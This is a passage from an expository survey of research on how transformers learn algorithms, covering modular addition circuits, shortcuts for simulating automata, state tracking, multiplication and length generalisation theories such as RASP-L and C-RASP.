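In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that networks can learn modular addition in more than one way. They called Nanda and colleagues' method the Clock and described a second method, the Pizza. Both start by placing the two numbers on a circle, but the Pizza then takes the point halfway between them.

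For 8 + 6 on the 12-hour clock, the point halfway between the two numbers is inside the circle, at 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. For 1 + 1, the halfway point is at 30°, and doubling that also gives 60°. All pairs with the same sum have halfway points on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line to get the sum.

The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The halfway point for 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the one for 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The formulas for the scores show the difference, with $w$ as the angle of one step:

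$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \big|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor in the Pizza is 1 when the two numbers are equal and 0 when they are opposite each other on a circle. A network can compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In a Pizza network that added modulo 59, accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

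The Clock must multiply its inputs, which attention can do because it multiplies each token's information by a weight that depends on the tokens. The Pizza needs only additions and absolute values, and an MLP can easily build an absolute value from two ReLUs. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of learned attention from none to normal. Networks with weak attention mostly learned the Pizza, and those with strong attention mostly learned the Clock. Wider networks, whose MLPs are more capable, needed stronger attention to learn the Clock.

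This looks like algorithmic alignment, with the architecture influencing which of two exact methods training finds. But the two methods explained only some of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, compared with about 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the other networks' methods largely unexplained.

### Are they the same algorithm?

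Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, disagree that the two kinds of network use different algorithms. They took the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released and examined all the neurons for one frequency together, just before the MLP applies its ReLU. A Clock should already have computed the position of the sum by then, so its values should form a circle. But both networks' values formed a filled disc, as expected of a Pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed almost the same pattern with and without learned attention. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

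Nanda and colleagues did find the cosine of the sum in their network, but they found it after the ReLU, where both methods predict it. The dispute is about how the network gets there. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, show how a network can do it without multiplying its inputs. They studied two-layer networks that add modulo 23. Each neuron settles on a single frequency and adds two waves, one for each input:

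$$\cos(wa + \phi) + \cos(wb + \phi)$$

The shift $\phi$ differs between neurons. For their theory, they replaced the ReLU with squaring. The square of a sum contains a product, since $(x+y)^2 = x^2 + 2xy + y^2$, and this supplies the multiplication. It also produces unwanted terms that depend on $\phi$. The output weights have a shift of $2\phi$, so when the neurons' shifts are spread evenly around the circle, these terms cancel. What remains is proportional to

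$$\cos^2\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

This is the Pizza formula with a square in place of the absolute value. No single neuron gives a reliable answer, and He, Wang and colleagues compare the way the neurons combine to a majority vote. Adding up the formula over all frequencies gives the right answer the highest score, but the result is still slightly flawed because $2a$ and $2b$ also score above the rest, by half as much. For 3 + 5, the scores peak at 8, with smaller peaks at 6 and 10.

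The frequency a neuron settles on depends on its random starting weights. The frequency that starts strongest and best aligned grows fastest and crowds out the others. Two networks can therefore use different frequencies and still work the same way. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this analysis assumes waves are the right way to describe the weights, and looks for the reason in the statistics of the training data.

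*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general description that covers both methods. It builds on the Chinese remainder theorem, which allows a number to be identified from its remainders. For example, several numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, but only 10 also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

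A prime such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors in this way. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use an approximate version, in which each frequency picks out a group of numbers that are close together on its circle. The right answer is in every group, but few wrong answers are in many of them.

They also proved how many frequencies this takes. Suppose a network picks $m$ frequencies at random for addition modulo $n$. With probability at least $\rho$, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than a fraction $\delta$ of the top score if

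$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For $n = 113$, a network needs four frequencies for an even chance of a 10% lead, close to the five in Nanda and colleagues' network. For $n = 12{,}769$, which is 113 squared, it needs only eight. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of $n$, except in MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned positions for the numbers. Those used every available frequency, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

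Whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm depends partly on how detailed the description is. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that run the same breadth-first search but store their lists differently. This comparison is reasonable for many purposes, but such a general description doesn't predict which sums are hard for a network. In Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network, the score of the right answer depended strongly on how far apart the two inputs were, and much less so in their Clock network.

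## What shortcuts do transformers learn in place of step-by-step computation?

The modular addition circuits combine only two numbers, but many algorithms run one step after another, with more steps for longer inputs. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so one with 12 layers can't carry out 100 instructions at one per layer. It has to compress the computation or approximate it.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) describes this limit in terms of parallel computing. If a transformer's internal numbers have limited precision, everything it can compute in one pass belongs to TC⁰, a class of problems that enough processors working together can solve in a constant number of steps. The design that makes transformers fast to train on parallel hardware therefore also restricts what they can compute. (A language model can gain extra steps by writing out intermediate results, since each new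 token takes another pass.)

### Combining steps in pairs

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied how far a shallow transformer can compress a sequential computation. They used finite automata, machines with a finite set of states $Q$ and a rule $\delta$ that gives the next state from the current state and the next input:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

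The parity automaton, for example, has two states, "even" and "odd". An input of 1 switches the state and an input of 0 leaves it unchanged, so the final state shows whether the number of ones was even or odd.

Applying the rule one input at a time takes $T$ steps for $T$ inputs, but there is a faster way, which is easiest to see with objects that swap places. Suppose three objects start in the order ABC and there are four instructions: swap the first two, swap the last two, swap the first two, swap the last two. Carrying them out one at a time gives BAC, BCA, CBA and finally CAB.

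The alternative is to combine the instructions before applying them to the objects. "Swap the first two, then swap the last two" has the same effect as "move the first object to the end". Both pairs of instructions reduce to this move, and doing it twice moves the first two objects to the end, which turns ABC into CAB.

That took two rounds instead of four steps, and a transformer layer can process all the pairs in a round at once. Doubling the number of instructions adds one round, so 100 instructions take seven rounds and a million take 20. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton this way, with a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of $T$ and a width that grows at most with the square of the number of states.

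They call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than $T$. This one is exact on all inputs, although it can find the order after four instructions without first finding the order after three. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that logarithmic depth is also enough for a more uniform kind of transformer, and for determining whether two graph nodes are connected. In its experiments, the depth that transformers needed to learn automata closely matched the theory.

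### When a fixed number of layers is enough

A transformer can compute parity with just one layer, rather than a logarithmic number. If attention gives every position equal weight, it produces the average of the bits, which reveals how many ones there are. The layer's MLP then turns this count into "even" or "odd". The MLP must be wide, because its output has to switch between two values every time the count goes up by one.

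Liu and colleagues extended this to many other automata using a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes, which breaks an automaton into simple parts, much as a whole number factors into primes. For *solvable* automata, the parts are counters that wrap around to zero and memory units that hold the last value written to them. A single layer can simulate each part, so the total depth depends on the number of states but not on the length of the input. For example, two counters can track the order of three objects, one recording whether the number of swaps is odd or even and the other counting rotations and wrapping around at three.

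An automaton that can rearrange five objects in every possible way isn't solvable, because no collection of counters can reproduce those rearrangements. Liu and colleagues proved that no transformer of fixed depth, polynomial width and logarithmic precision can simulate such an automaton on inputs of every length, unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a seemingly larger class of problems.

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves a limit without any such condition. Its task is to apply a chain of functions supplied in the input, with a longer chain for a deeper network. A transformer with $L$ layers fails if

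$$H d p \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads, $d$ their dimension, $p$ the number of bits of precision and $n$ the length of the input. The exponent shrinks very quickly with depth. For two layers it is 1/256, so even if $Hdp$ were only 2, the theorem would apply only to inputs of more than 10⁷⁷ tokens. It proves that a limit exists but can't explain why any real transformer fails on a short problem.

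### Exact on paper, brittle after training

Liu and colleagues then tested whether transformers learn these shortcuts in training. They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random input sequences of length 100, labelled with the correct state at every position. For every automaton, including the one that rearranges five objects, the best of 20 runs got over 99% of states right on new sequences. Memorisation can't explain this, because each network was trained on at most a million of at least $2^{100}$ possible sequences. More complex automata needed deeper networks, as the theory predicts. But training was unstable, and some networks lost accuracy as it continued.

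One automaton that Liu and colleagues studied represents a robot that moves left or right along a row of squares and stops at the walls. In a network trained on this task, they found attention heads that located the robot's most recent contact with each wall, as in a two-layer solution they had constructed. For the most part, though, they didn't establish which shortcuts the networks had learned.

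Their parity networks were trained on sequences in which each bit was a one with probability 1/2. Accuracy fell when ones became more or less common, and the errors were concentrated on sequences with unusual numbers of ones. One would expect this if the networks count the ones and then convert the count into "even" or "odd". A random sequence of 100 bits nearly always has between 35 and 65 ones, so the training data contain almost no full-length examples with 90. Training does not teach an MLP to continue the alternation between even and odd beyond the counts in those data.

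The parity automaton avoids this problem because it has only two states, and both occur in almost every training sequence. The counting method replaces them with 101 possible counts, many of which hardly ever occur. The method is exact if the MLP handles every count correctly, but training doesn't guarantee this.

Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and updates a single state, made no errors on either test. It also learned more reliably when the training data revealed only some of the states. Liu and colleagues conclude that parallel shortcuts make transformers faster but less reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

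### Two ways to track a changing order

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied how transformers internally track the order of three or five objects as they are rearranged. The five-object version is a good test case because every problem in NC¹, including the simulation of any finite automaton, can be turned into it. They mainly studied Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model, which they trained on 900,000 sequences of 100 rearrangements, each labelled with the correct order after every rearrangement.

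Different methods of computing the order should leave different patterns in a network's layers. One test for these patterns used a probe, a simple linear classifier trained to predict the current order from a layer's hidden values. With each extra layer, the probe should be able to predict the order at one more position if the network works step by step, or at twice as many positions if it combines instructions in pairs.

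In the other test, the researchers changed the first instruction in a sequence, which changes the final order, and ran the network on the altered version. At one layer, they replaced the hidden values for an opening stretch of the sequence with those from the original run. If this restored the original answer, that stretch still carried the information about the first instruction. When a network combines instructions in pairs, this information moves towards the end of the sequence in ever larger jumps, so the stretch they have to replace to restore the answer should double in length with each layer.

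The models consistently fell into two groups. Some combined instructions in pairs, as in the ABC example. Others first worked out whether the number of swaps was odd or even (its parity), then found the rest of the answer by a similar pairwise method. In the ABC example, the number of swaps is even, which leaves only ABC, BCA and CAB out of six possible orders. In one of these parity-first models, a probe at about the second layer gave the correct order a probability of one third, which is what we would expect if only the parity were known.

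These models also had attention heads that focused on instructions equivalent to an odd number of swaps. In three-object models, the clearest such head showed this pattern at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3% for the closest candidate in a model that only combined pairs. Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step simulation, and no model that solved the three-object task in a fixed number of layers, although theory shows this is possible.

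Both groups of models were almost perfect up to roughly the training length, and then their accuracy dropped sharply. Models that only combined pairs generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity-first models did. In the parity-first models, parity was still correct at lengths where the full order was already wrong, so the errors came from how these models tracked everything other than parity.

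Model size had little effect on which method a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods, whether or not they were pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to combine pairs if they were pretrained on text and to use parity if they started from random weights. Sometimes, changing only the order of the training examples switched the method a model learned.

Li and colleagues could also influence which method a model learned. Models first trained to predict parity then learned the parity-first method. Randomly initialised models first trained to predict the next symbol in artificial documents with recurring topics always learned to combine pairs. Training on documents of random symbols had no such effect. So when an architecture suits two methods, earlier training can determine which one the model learns.

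The probes and interventions rule out some methods but don't prove that a model uses the remaining one, since a different mechanism could produce the same results. Li and colleagues also don't settle whether language models use either method to follow events in ordinary text.

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out that a transformer often doesn't have to track a state, because it can look back over its entire input. To find where someone left their keys, it may only need the last sentence in which the keys moved. This shortcut works for a variable that a program sets directly, but not for one that the program repeatedly updates from its old value, as in "add one to x".

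*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) uses this distinction to grade tasks into four levels. At the easiest level, a program sets each variable once and never changes it. At the second, it can overwrite variables, and at the third, it can update them based on their current values. The hardest level involves automata of any kind. None of the pretrained models tested, including closed frontier models, reliably solved the third level on long inputs.

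### Logic problems and the number of rules

The shortcuts above are exact in principle, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) found one that isn't in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. They trained BERT, an early transformer language model, on simple logic problems to decide whether a statement follows from some facts and rules.

Suppose we know that Alice is kind and calm. The rules are that anyone kind and calm is also brave, and anyone brave is also proud. To check whether Alice is proud, the forward chaining algorithm adds "brave" to the known facts in the first round and "proud" in the second.

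Zhang and colleagues first wrote this algorithm into BERT's weights by hand, with one round per layer. This 12-layer network solved every problem of up to ten steps. The problems in their training data needed at most six steps, so BERT had enough depth and expressive power to solve them.

They then trained BERT in the usual way on data from two generators. A "rules first" generator picks facts and rules at random and computes which statements follow. An "answers first" generator randomly assigns true or false to each statement, then picks facts and rules to match. Both can produce every problem in the set, but with different probabilities. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by the number of reasoning steps.

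| Trained on | Tested on | 1 step | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 96.0 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 66.9 | 54.2 | 69.2 |

Training on both generators together didn't solve the problem. The network scored 95.6% on new six-step problems from the same mixture, but only 55.2% after a slight change to the "answers first" generator.

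Zhang and colleagues argue that BERT relied on statistical clues, such as the number of rules in a problem. A statement is more likely to follow when there are more rules. In the "rules first" data, the answer was "true" for half of the problems with 38 rules but for 93% of those with 80. A network can therefore do better than chance by counting the rules and ignoring their content.

BERT had used the number of rules as a clue to the answer. The original network's accuracy on six-step problems fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on a version of the "rules first" data in which that number was almost useless for predicting the answer. Training on this balanced data instead raised accuracy on six-step "answers first" problems from 57.3% to 68.1%.

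But removing that clue closed less than a third of the original 38-point gap. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rest to other clues, such as the number of facts and the average length of the rules. They show that balancing several clues at once quickly becomes impractical. For one combination of three clues, 99.1% of the answers were "true", so balancing it would require generating at least 55 times as much data.

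This is plausible, but they didn't show that other clues explain all of the remaining gap. They conclude that BERT hadn't learned to reason, and the results for the "answers first" network support this, since it often failed on problems with a single step. The "rules first" network is less clear, because it transferred almost perfectly to problems of up to two steps and then got steadily worse. That could also mean it had learned a few rounds of forward chaining and guessed when a problem needed more.

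### Computation graphs in *Faith and Fate*

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) made a similar argument about large language models. They drew a computation graph for each problem. For 7 × 49, the graph starts with 7 × 9 = 63, which gives a final digit of 3 and a carry of 6. It then computes 7 × 4 = 28, adds the carry to get 34, and joins the parts to make 343. The length of the graph's longest chain measures how many steps depend on one another.

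The other two tasks are logic puzzles and a dynamic programming problem. In the logic puzzles, clues such as "Arnold is in the third house" determine who lives where and owns what. The dynamic programming problem is to choose numbers from a list with the largest possible total, without choosing any two that are next to each other. For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the algorithm works from right to left and finds the best possible total from each position onwards. These totals are 2, 5, 5, 7 and 8, and choosing 3 and 5 gives the total of 8.

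The models they tested are now mainly of historical interest. In early 2023, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and ChatGPT got 55%. On all three tasks, accuracy fell to nearly zero as the graphs grew.

Their training experiments give more direct evidence of what a transformer learns. They trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, with numbers of up to four digits by two digits. It was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it on written-out steps, and on the other two tasks. Training on multiplication for 60 epochs, which cost $50,000, did not lead to grokking.

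### Do correct answers depend on familiar parts?

Dziri and colleagues proposed that the models match pieces of a problem to pieces they have seen before. To test this, they checked how often each step a model wrote out, together with everything leading up to it, occurred in the training data. These pieces were considerably more common in the training data when the final answer was right than when it was wrong.

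Some of this difference comes from the test itself, because the training examples contain no mistakes. A step with a mistake can't match any of them, and neither can any later step that depends on it. A network that ran the algorithm correctly except for occasional errors would therefore also show a difference between right and wrong answers. Dziri and colleagues describe their result as a correlation and say only that pattern matching "may be" the cause.

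Their error analysis is harder to explain away. Training in this experiment left out four-digit by two-digit multiplications, and 82.3% of the correct final answers on that size came after at least one mistake in the written steps. Those answers can't have depended on the written steps in the way the algorithm requires.

A model can also get parts of an answer right without doing the full calculation. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. The first digits of the two numbers provide about 79% of the information needed to identify the first digit of the product. The models learned such patterns, which explains how they can get the beginning and end of an answer right but the middle wrong.

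Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) developed a more precise test in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. In their simplest task, one random table maps two symbols to a hidden intermediate symbol, and a second random table maps that symbol and a third input symbol to the answer. Because the tables follow no arithmetic rule, a network can only learn which pairs are interchangeable. If "red, cup" and "blue, hat" give the same answer whenever the third symbol is the same, and the network was trained on the answer to "red, cup, moon", it can work out the answer to "blue, hat, moon".

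Chang and colleagues trained an 8-layer transformer on 10,000 examples with 50 symbols. When no chain of substitutions between interchangeable parts connected a test problem to a training example, accuracy stayed at the chance level of one in fifty. When a chain did exist, accuracy depended on how many training examples supported the substitutions, and problems with little support improved only after very long training. These limits held even when the network had been trained on both of the table entries a problem needed, so it also needed evidence about which parts were interchangeable. Because the task can only be solved by pattern matching, it can't show how much a network relies on pattern matching when there is a general rule to find.

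### How quickly do small errors add up?

Dziri and colleagues also argued that long computations are bound to fail because errors accumulate. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance of a mistake at each step and $c$ the maximum chance that a wrong intermediate value is put right by luck. The probability $s_n$ of being correct after $n$ steps then satisfies

$$s_n \le (1-\epsilon-c)\,s_{n-1} + c$$

If a model never recovers from an error by luck, its chance of a correct result after $n$ steps is at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate per step. With a 1% error rate, this chance is 90% after ten steps, 37% after 100 and about 0.004% after 1,000. If the chance of recovery, $c$, is 0.1% per step, the limit for very long computations is $c/(c+\epsilon)$, or about 9%.

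The calculation is correct if the error rate stays above some fixed level and the network can't notice and correct its mistakes. As Dziri and colleagues note, nothing in it is specific to transformers, so it applies equally to a person doing long multiplication without checking. At an error rate of one in 10,000 steps, a 1,000-step computation still comes out right about 90% of the time. The argument doesn't apply to the discrete-state networks that Rodionov and Prokhorenkova verified, because those networks make no mistakes.

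### Why the middle digits are hard

Multiplication shows more clearly what goes wrong in training. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres et al., 2025) compared two small transformers with the same architecture (two layers and four attention heads) on four-digit by four-digit problems. One trained only on questions and answers and got less than 1% right. The other started with written-out steps, which the researchers removed a few at a time until only questions and answers were left. It got 100% right without writing any steps.

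A smaller example, 47 × 83, shows what the network has to keep track of. Multiplying the last digits gives 7 × 3 = 21, so the answer ends in 1, and we carry the 2. The next digit needs two products, 7 × 8 and 4 × 3, plus the carry. These add up to 56 + 12 + 2 = 70, so we write 0 and carry 7. Finally, 4 × 8 + 7 = 39, so the answer is 3,901. The running sums 21, 70 and 39 determine every digit and carry. In a four-digit problem, the fourth digit from the right of the answer already depends on ten products.

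In the successful network, attention in the first layer picked out pairs of digits and stored information about their products at various positions. The second layer then collected the pairs it needed for each digit of the answer. A linear probe could read the running sums from this network much more accurately than from the failed one.

The failed network quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right. It never learned the four in between. A 12-layer version failed in the same way, so a shortage of layers wasn't the cause. When Bai and colleagues gave a network the extra task of predicting the running sums during training, it learned to multiply without seeing written steps. As with the label that made the insertion-sort network work, a person had to know which intermediate value to supply.

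*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication is hard to learn because the two numbers are written in a single line, which puts digits that must be combined far apart. If the products of all pairs of digits are laid out in a grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network that repeatedly applies one local rule to this grid needs just 321 parameters to multiply.

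## When does a transformer learn a rule that works at any length?

A rule that uses only neighbouring cells, like the one for multiplying on a grid, works for numbers of any length. To test whether a transformer has learned such a rule, researchers usually train it on short inputs and test it on longer ones. A lookup table fails this test because it has no entries for the longer inputs. A rule tied to one length also fails. In "381+619", the hundreds digits are the first and fifth characters, so a network trained only on three-digit numbers could learn to add those two characters, but in a sum of four-digit numbers the fifth character is the plus sign.

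A network that works on longer inputs may still use different steps from the expected ones. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to count from one number to another. Given "2, 5", for example, the network should produce 2, 3, 4, 5. After training on sequences of up to 50 numbers, the networks counted almost perfectly on sequences of 100. The obvious program for this task adds 1 to the latest number and stops at the end number. To test whether the networks followed it, the researchers replaced the networks' own outputs with random numbers. The networks almost always added 1 to whatever number came last, though some missed the end number or stopped too early. This suggests that they use the program, but the test only examined their outputs, not how they compute them.

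### Short programs for transformers

Zhou and colleagues wanted to predict which tasks a transformer can learn well enough to handle inputs longer than those it trained on. They started from RASP, a programming language that Gail Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to match what a transformer can do. Each line of a RASP program either performs the same operation at every position or gathers information from other positions, as attention does. RASP has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

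Their restricted version, RASP-L, leaves out operations that a transformer could represent but would struggle to learn. It allows only small whole numbers. A program can check which of two positions comes first, or move one place forwards or back, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

The RASP-L conjecture is that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs than it was trained on if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The training data must also be varied enough that no shorter program fits it but fails on longer inputs. In the counting task, for example, networks trained on sequences of a single length didn't generalise at all. The conjecture is about which tasks transformers generalise on, and it doesn't imply that the trained weights contain the program.

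The conjecture resembles algorithmic alignment. Each line of RASP-L fits into at most one transformer layer, so a short program divides a task among the network's parts, much as the module functions do in Xu and colleagues' definition. But their measure $M$ counts training examples and applies only to test inputs like the training ones, whereas the conjecture measures difficulty by program length and concerns longer inputs. It is closer to linear algorithmic alignment, which also deals with unfamiliar inputs by limiting what the learned parts have to compute. Program length has the same practical weakness as $M$. There is probably no feasible way to find the shortest program, so failing to find a short one doesn't prove that none exists.

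### Copying with and without repeats

A short program can copy any string in which every symbol is different. Suppose the prompt is "a c d b" and the network has written "a c" so far. The program finds c in the prompt and writes the symbol that follows it, d. The same search works for a string of any length, and networks trained on strings of up to 40 symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly.

If the string contains only two symbols, this search no longer works. With the prompt "a b a a b" and "a b a" already written, the latest symbol, a, appears three times in the prompt, followed by b, a and b. To choose correctly, the network has to work out that it is writing the fourth symbol and look up the fourth symbol of the prompt, which requires arithmetic on positions. The networks failed to generalise on this version of the task.

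A task can therefore be easy for a transformer but laborious for an ordinary computer, or the reverse. Sorting takes many steps on a computer but one line of RASP-L, and transformers did well on lists of 50 numbers when the longest lists in their training had at least 35. Zhou and colleagues argue that this difference reconciles their results with those in *Faith and Fate*, where Dziri and colleagues used computation graphs that describe the steps for a conventional computer.

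They also tested the idea that transformers learn the shortest program that fits the data. A transformer had to say whether 20 bits were all ones, but the last five bits were always ones in the training data. The simplest polynomial that fits this data ignores those five bits, while the shortest RASP-L program checks all 20 bits for a zero. The trained transformer answered as that program would, getting every answer right when the zero was among the last five bits.

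### Reversed digits and index marks

Ordinary addition is hard for a transformer partly because people write the leading digit of the answer first. Changing 381 + 618 to 381 + 619 changes every digit of the answer, from 999 to 1000, so the network has to work out the whole chain of carries before it writes anything.

A transformer that writes the last digit of a sum first can work out each carry from the column before. In the tens column of 381 + 619, for example, 8 and 1 add up to 9, but the answer has a 0 there. A carry must have come in, so another goes out to the hundreds. The network still has to find the right pair of digits to add, and index marks help with that. With marks, 54 + 37 becomes "a5b4+a3b7" and the reversed answer is "b1a9". To write the digit after "a", the network finds the two earlier digits marked "a", much as it does when copying, so it doesn't have to calculate their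 positions.

Zhou and colleagues found that models trained without marks did not generalise to sums even five tokens longer than those in training. With marks, models generalised in both orders on random numbers, which rarely have long chains of carries. On 50-digit sums with the longest possible chains, models using the usual order failed, but most of 20 runs using the reversed order were perfect once training included numbers of more than 40 digits. Models using the usual order also generalised after the researchers balanced the training data to include long chains. The usual order does have a RASP-L program, though a much longer one than the reversed order has, so this result fits the conjecture's requirement for varied data.

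Success can depend heavily on chance. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, got transformers to add numbers 2.5 times as long as those in training, but the results varied greatly with the initial weights and the order of the training data. Some runs were almost perfect at 100 digits, while others scored 0% at 90.

### A guarantee for an ideal learner

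*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. For each length $n$, let $U_n$ be the set of transformers that can read up to $n$ tokens and answer correctly on every input of up to $n/2$ tokens. The learner picks a transformer from $U_n$ whose complexity score $\mathcal{R}$ is within $1/n$ of the lowest in the set.

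The score increases with the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights. It also penalises attention based purely on position, because such attention could accidentally link positions too far apart to occur together in training.

The theorem applies if one fixed algorithm solves the task at every length and uses positions only in limited ways, such as looking at nearby tokens or telling odd positions from even ones. Then, for any $n$ above some length $N_0$, every transformer the learner picks after fitting inputs up to length $n/2$ is correct on all inputs up to length $n$. This works because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many candidate algorithms. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, and the learner rejects it once the training inputs reach that length.

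To show that such an algorithm exists for a task, it is enough to write a program in C-RASP, a language whose main operation is counting:

$$C(i) = \#[\,j \le i : B(j)\,]$$

This gives the number of positions up to $i$ where some condition $B$ holds. For example, a program can use these counts to check whether a string of brackets is balanced, meaning that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point and the totals are equal at the end. The program is the same however long the string is.

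Some tasks have no such program. Huang and colleagues proved this for parity. They also proved that no algorithm of the kind the theorem covers can copy arbitrary strings or add $n$-digit numbers. In these algorithms, the second half of an input can receive only about $C \log N$ bits of information about the $N$ tokens in the first half, where $C$ is a constant. Doubling $N$ raises this limit by only a fixed number of bits, but copying a random string twice as long requires twice as much information.

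In their experiments, transformers were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and finally tested on inputs of 101 to 150. Of 17 simple languages that finite automata can recognise, 13 had C-RASP programs, and transformers generalised on all 13 and on none of the other four. One of the failures was checking whether the last symbol other than e is b, which only requires remembering one symbol. Liu and colleagues had shown that a single layer can act as such a memory unit, so the existence of an exact shortcut doesn't mean that training on short inputs will produce one that works on longer inputs.

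The theorem assumes a learner that fits every possible short input perfectly and minimises $\mathcal{R}$, which ordinary training doesn't do. It also gives no value for $N_0$. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved that no computable formula based on program size can give a sufficient training length, even for C-RASP programs with only two levels of counting. Such a program can check whether the numbers of different letters in a string solve an equation. No general method can decide whether such an equation has a whole-number solution, so none can distinguish a program that rejects every string from one that accepts only extremely long ones.

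The results are better for restricted programs. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) gives explicit bounds for a limited class with two levels. For transformers with fixed numerical precision, Yang and colleagues proved that a training length exponential in the program's size is always enough and sometimes necessary. These are worst-case results, and a simple task may need much shorter training inputs.

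### How well does C-RASP predict?

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives a fast procedure for deciding whether a language that a finite automaton can recognise has a C-RASP program. In its experiments, transformers generalised to longer inputs on languages that have such a program. On the other languages, accuracy collapsed soon after inputs exceeded the training length.

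A broader comparison found exceptions. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared the predictions of seven theories with training results. They trained transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256, using three model sizes, nine position encodings and five random seeds. They counted a task as solved if any single network passed at every size. C-RASP was right on 13 of 16 tasks, more than any other theory.

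Two of C-RASP's errors were on brackets with a limit on how deeply they can be nested. C-RASP has short programs for these tasks, but no transformer generalised on them. The third error was on the task of finding an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and returning the symbol that followed it. C-RASP can only count, so it predicts that this task is hard, but transformers generalised on it. This error depends partly on the version of the language. Huang and colleagues had added the ability to look at nearby positions, which is enough for some forms of the task, and RASP-L includes the operation too.

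A theory can also predict a failure correctly but for the wrong reason. C-RASP predicts that transformers will fail on longer parity problems, but in these experiments they couldn't even fit the training data. Altabaa and colleagues attribute this to difficulty in training rather than a limit on what transformers can express. Across the theories, predictions that a task is hard were more reliable than predictions that it is easy, because training may not find a program that solves the task even if one exists.

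### What written steps change

Parity becomes much easier if the network can write down intermediate results. Zhou and colleagues put a letter before every bit and had the network list the letters of the ones, each followed by a plus if the count so far was even or a minus if it was odd. For "a0b0c1d1e0", it writes "+c−d+". Each new sign depends only on the previous one, so the network doesn't have to do the whole calculation in a single pass. Some networks trained on up to 30 bits were perfectly accurate at 50 bits, as were all the networks trained on up to 40.

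Writing out intermediate steps can also hurt performance. Transformers can find the most common symbol in a string and generalise well without writing out any steps first. When Zhou and colleagues made them write intermediate results in a format that no short program could produce, their final answers got worse. Earlier, Liu and colleagues had got transformers to track automata on longer inputs by combining written steps with a bias towards recent tokens.

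With enough written steps, a transformer can in principle carry out any computation. But in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) proved that if all tokens come from a fixed set, the length guarantee covers only problems in TC⁰, the class a single pass is already limited to. Written steps still help within that class. To find whether the number of ones in 1101 is odd or even, a network can write "even, odd, even, odd", stopping when it has written one more word than there are ones. The last word is the answer, and each step only has to compare two counts.

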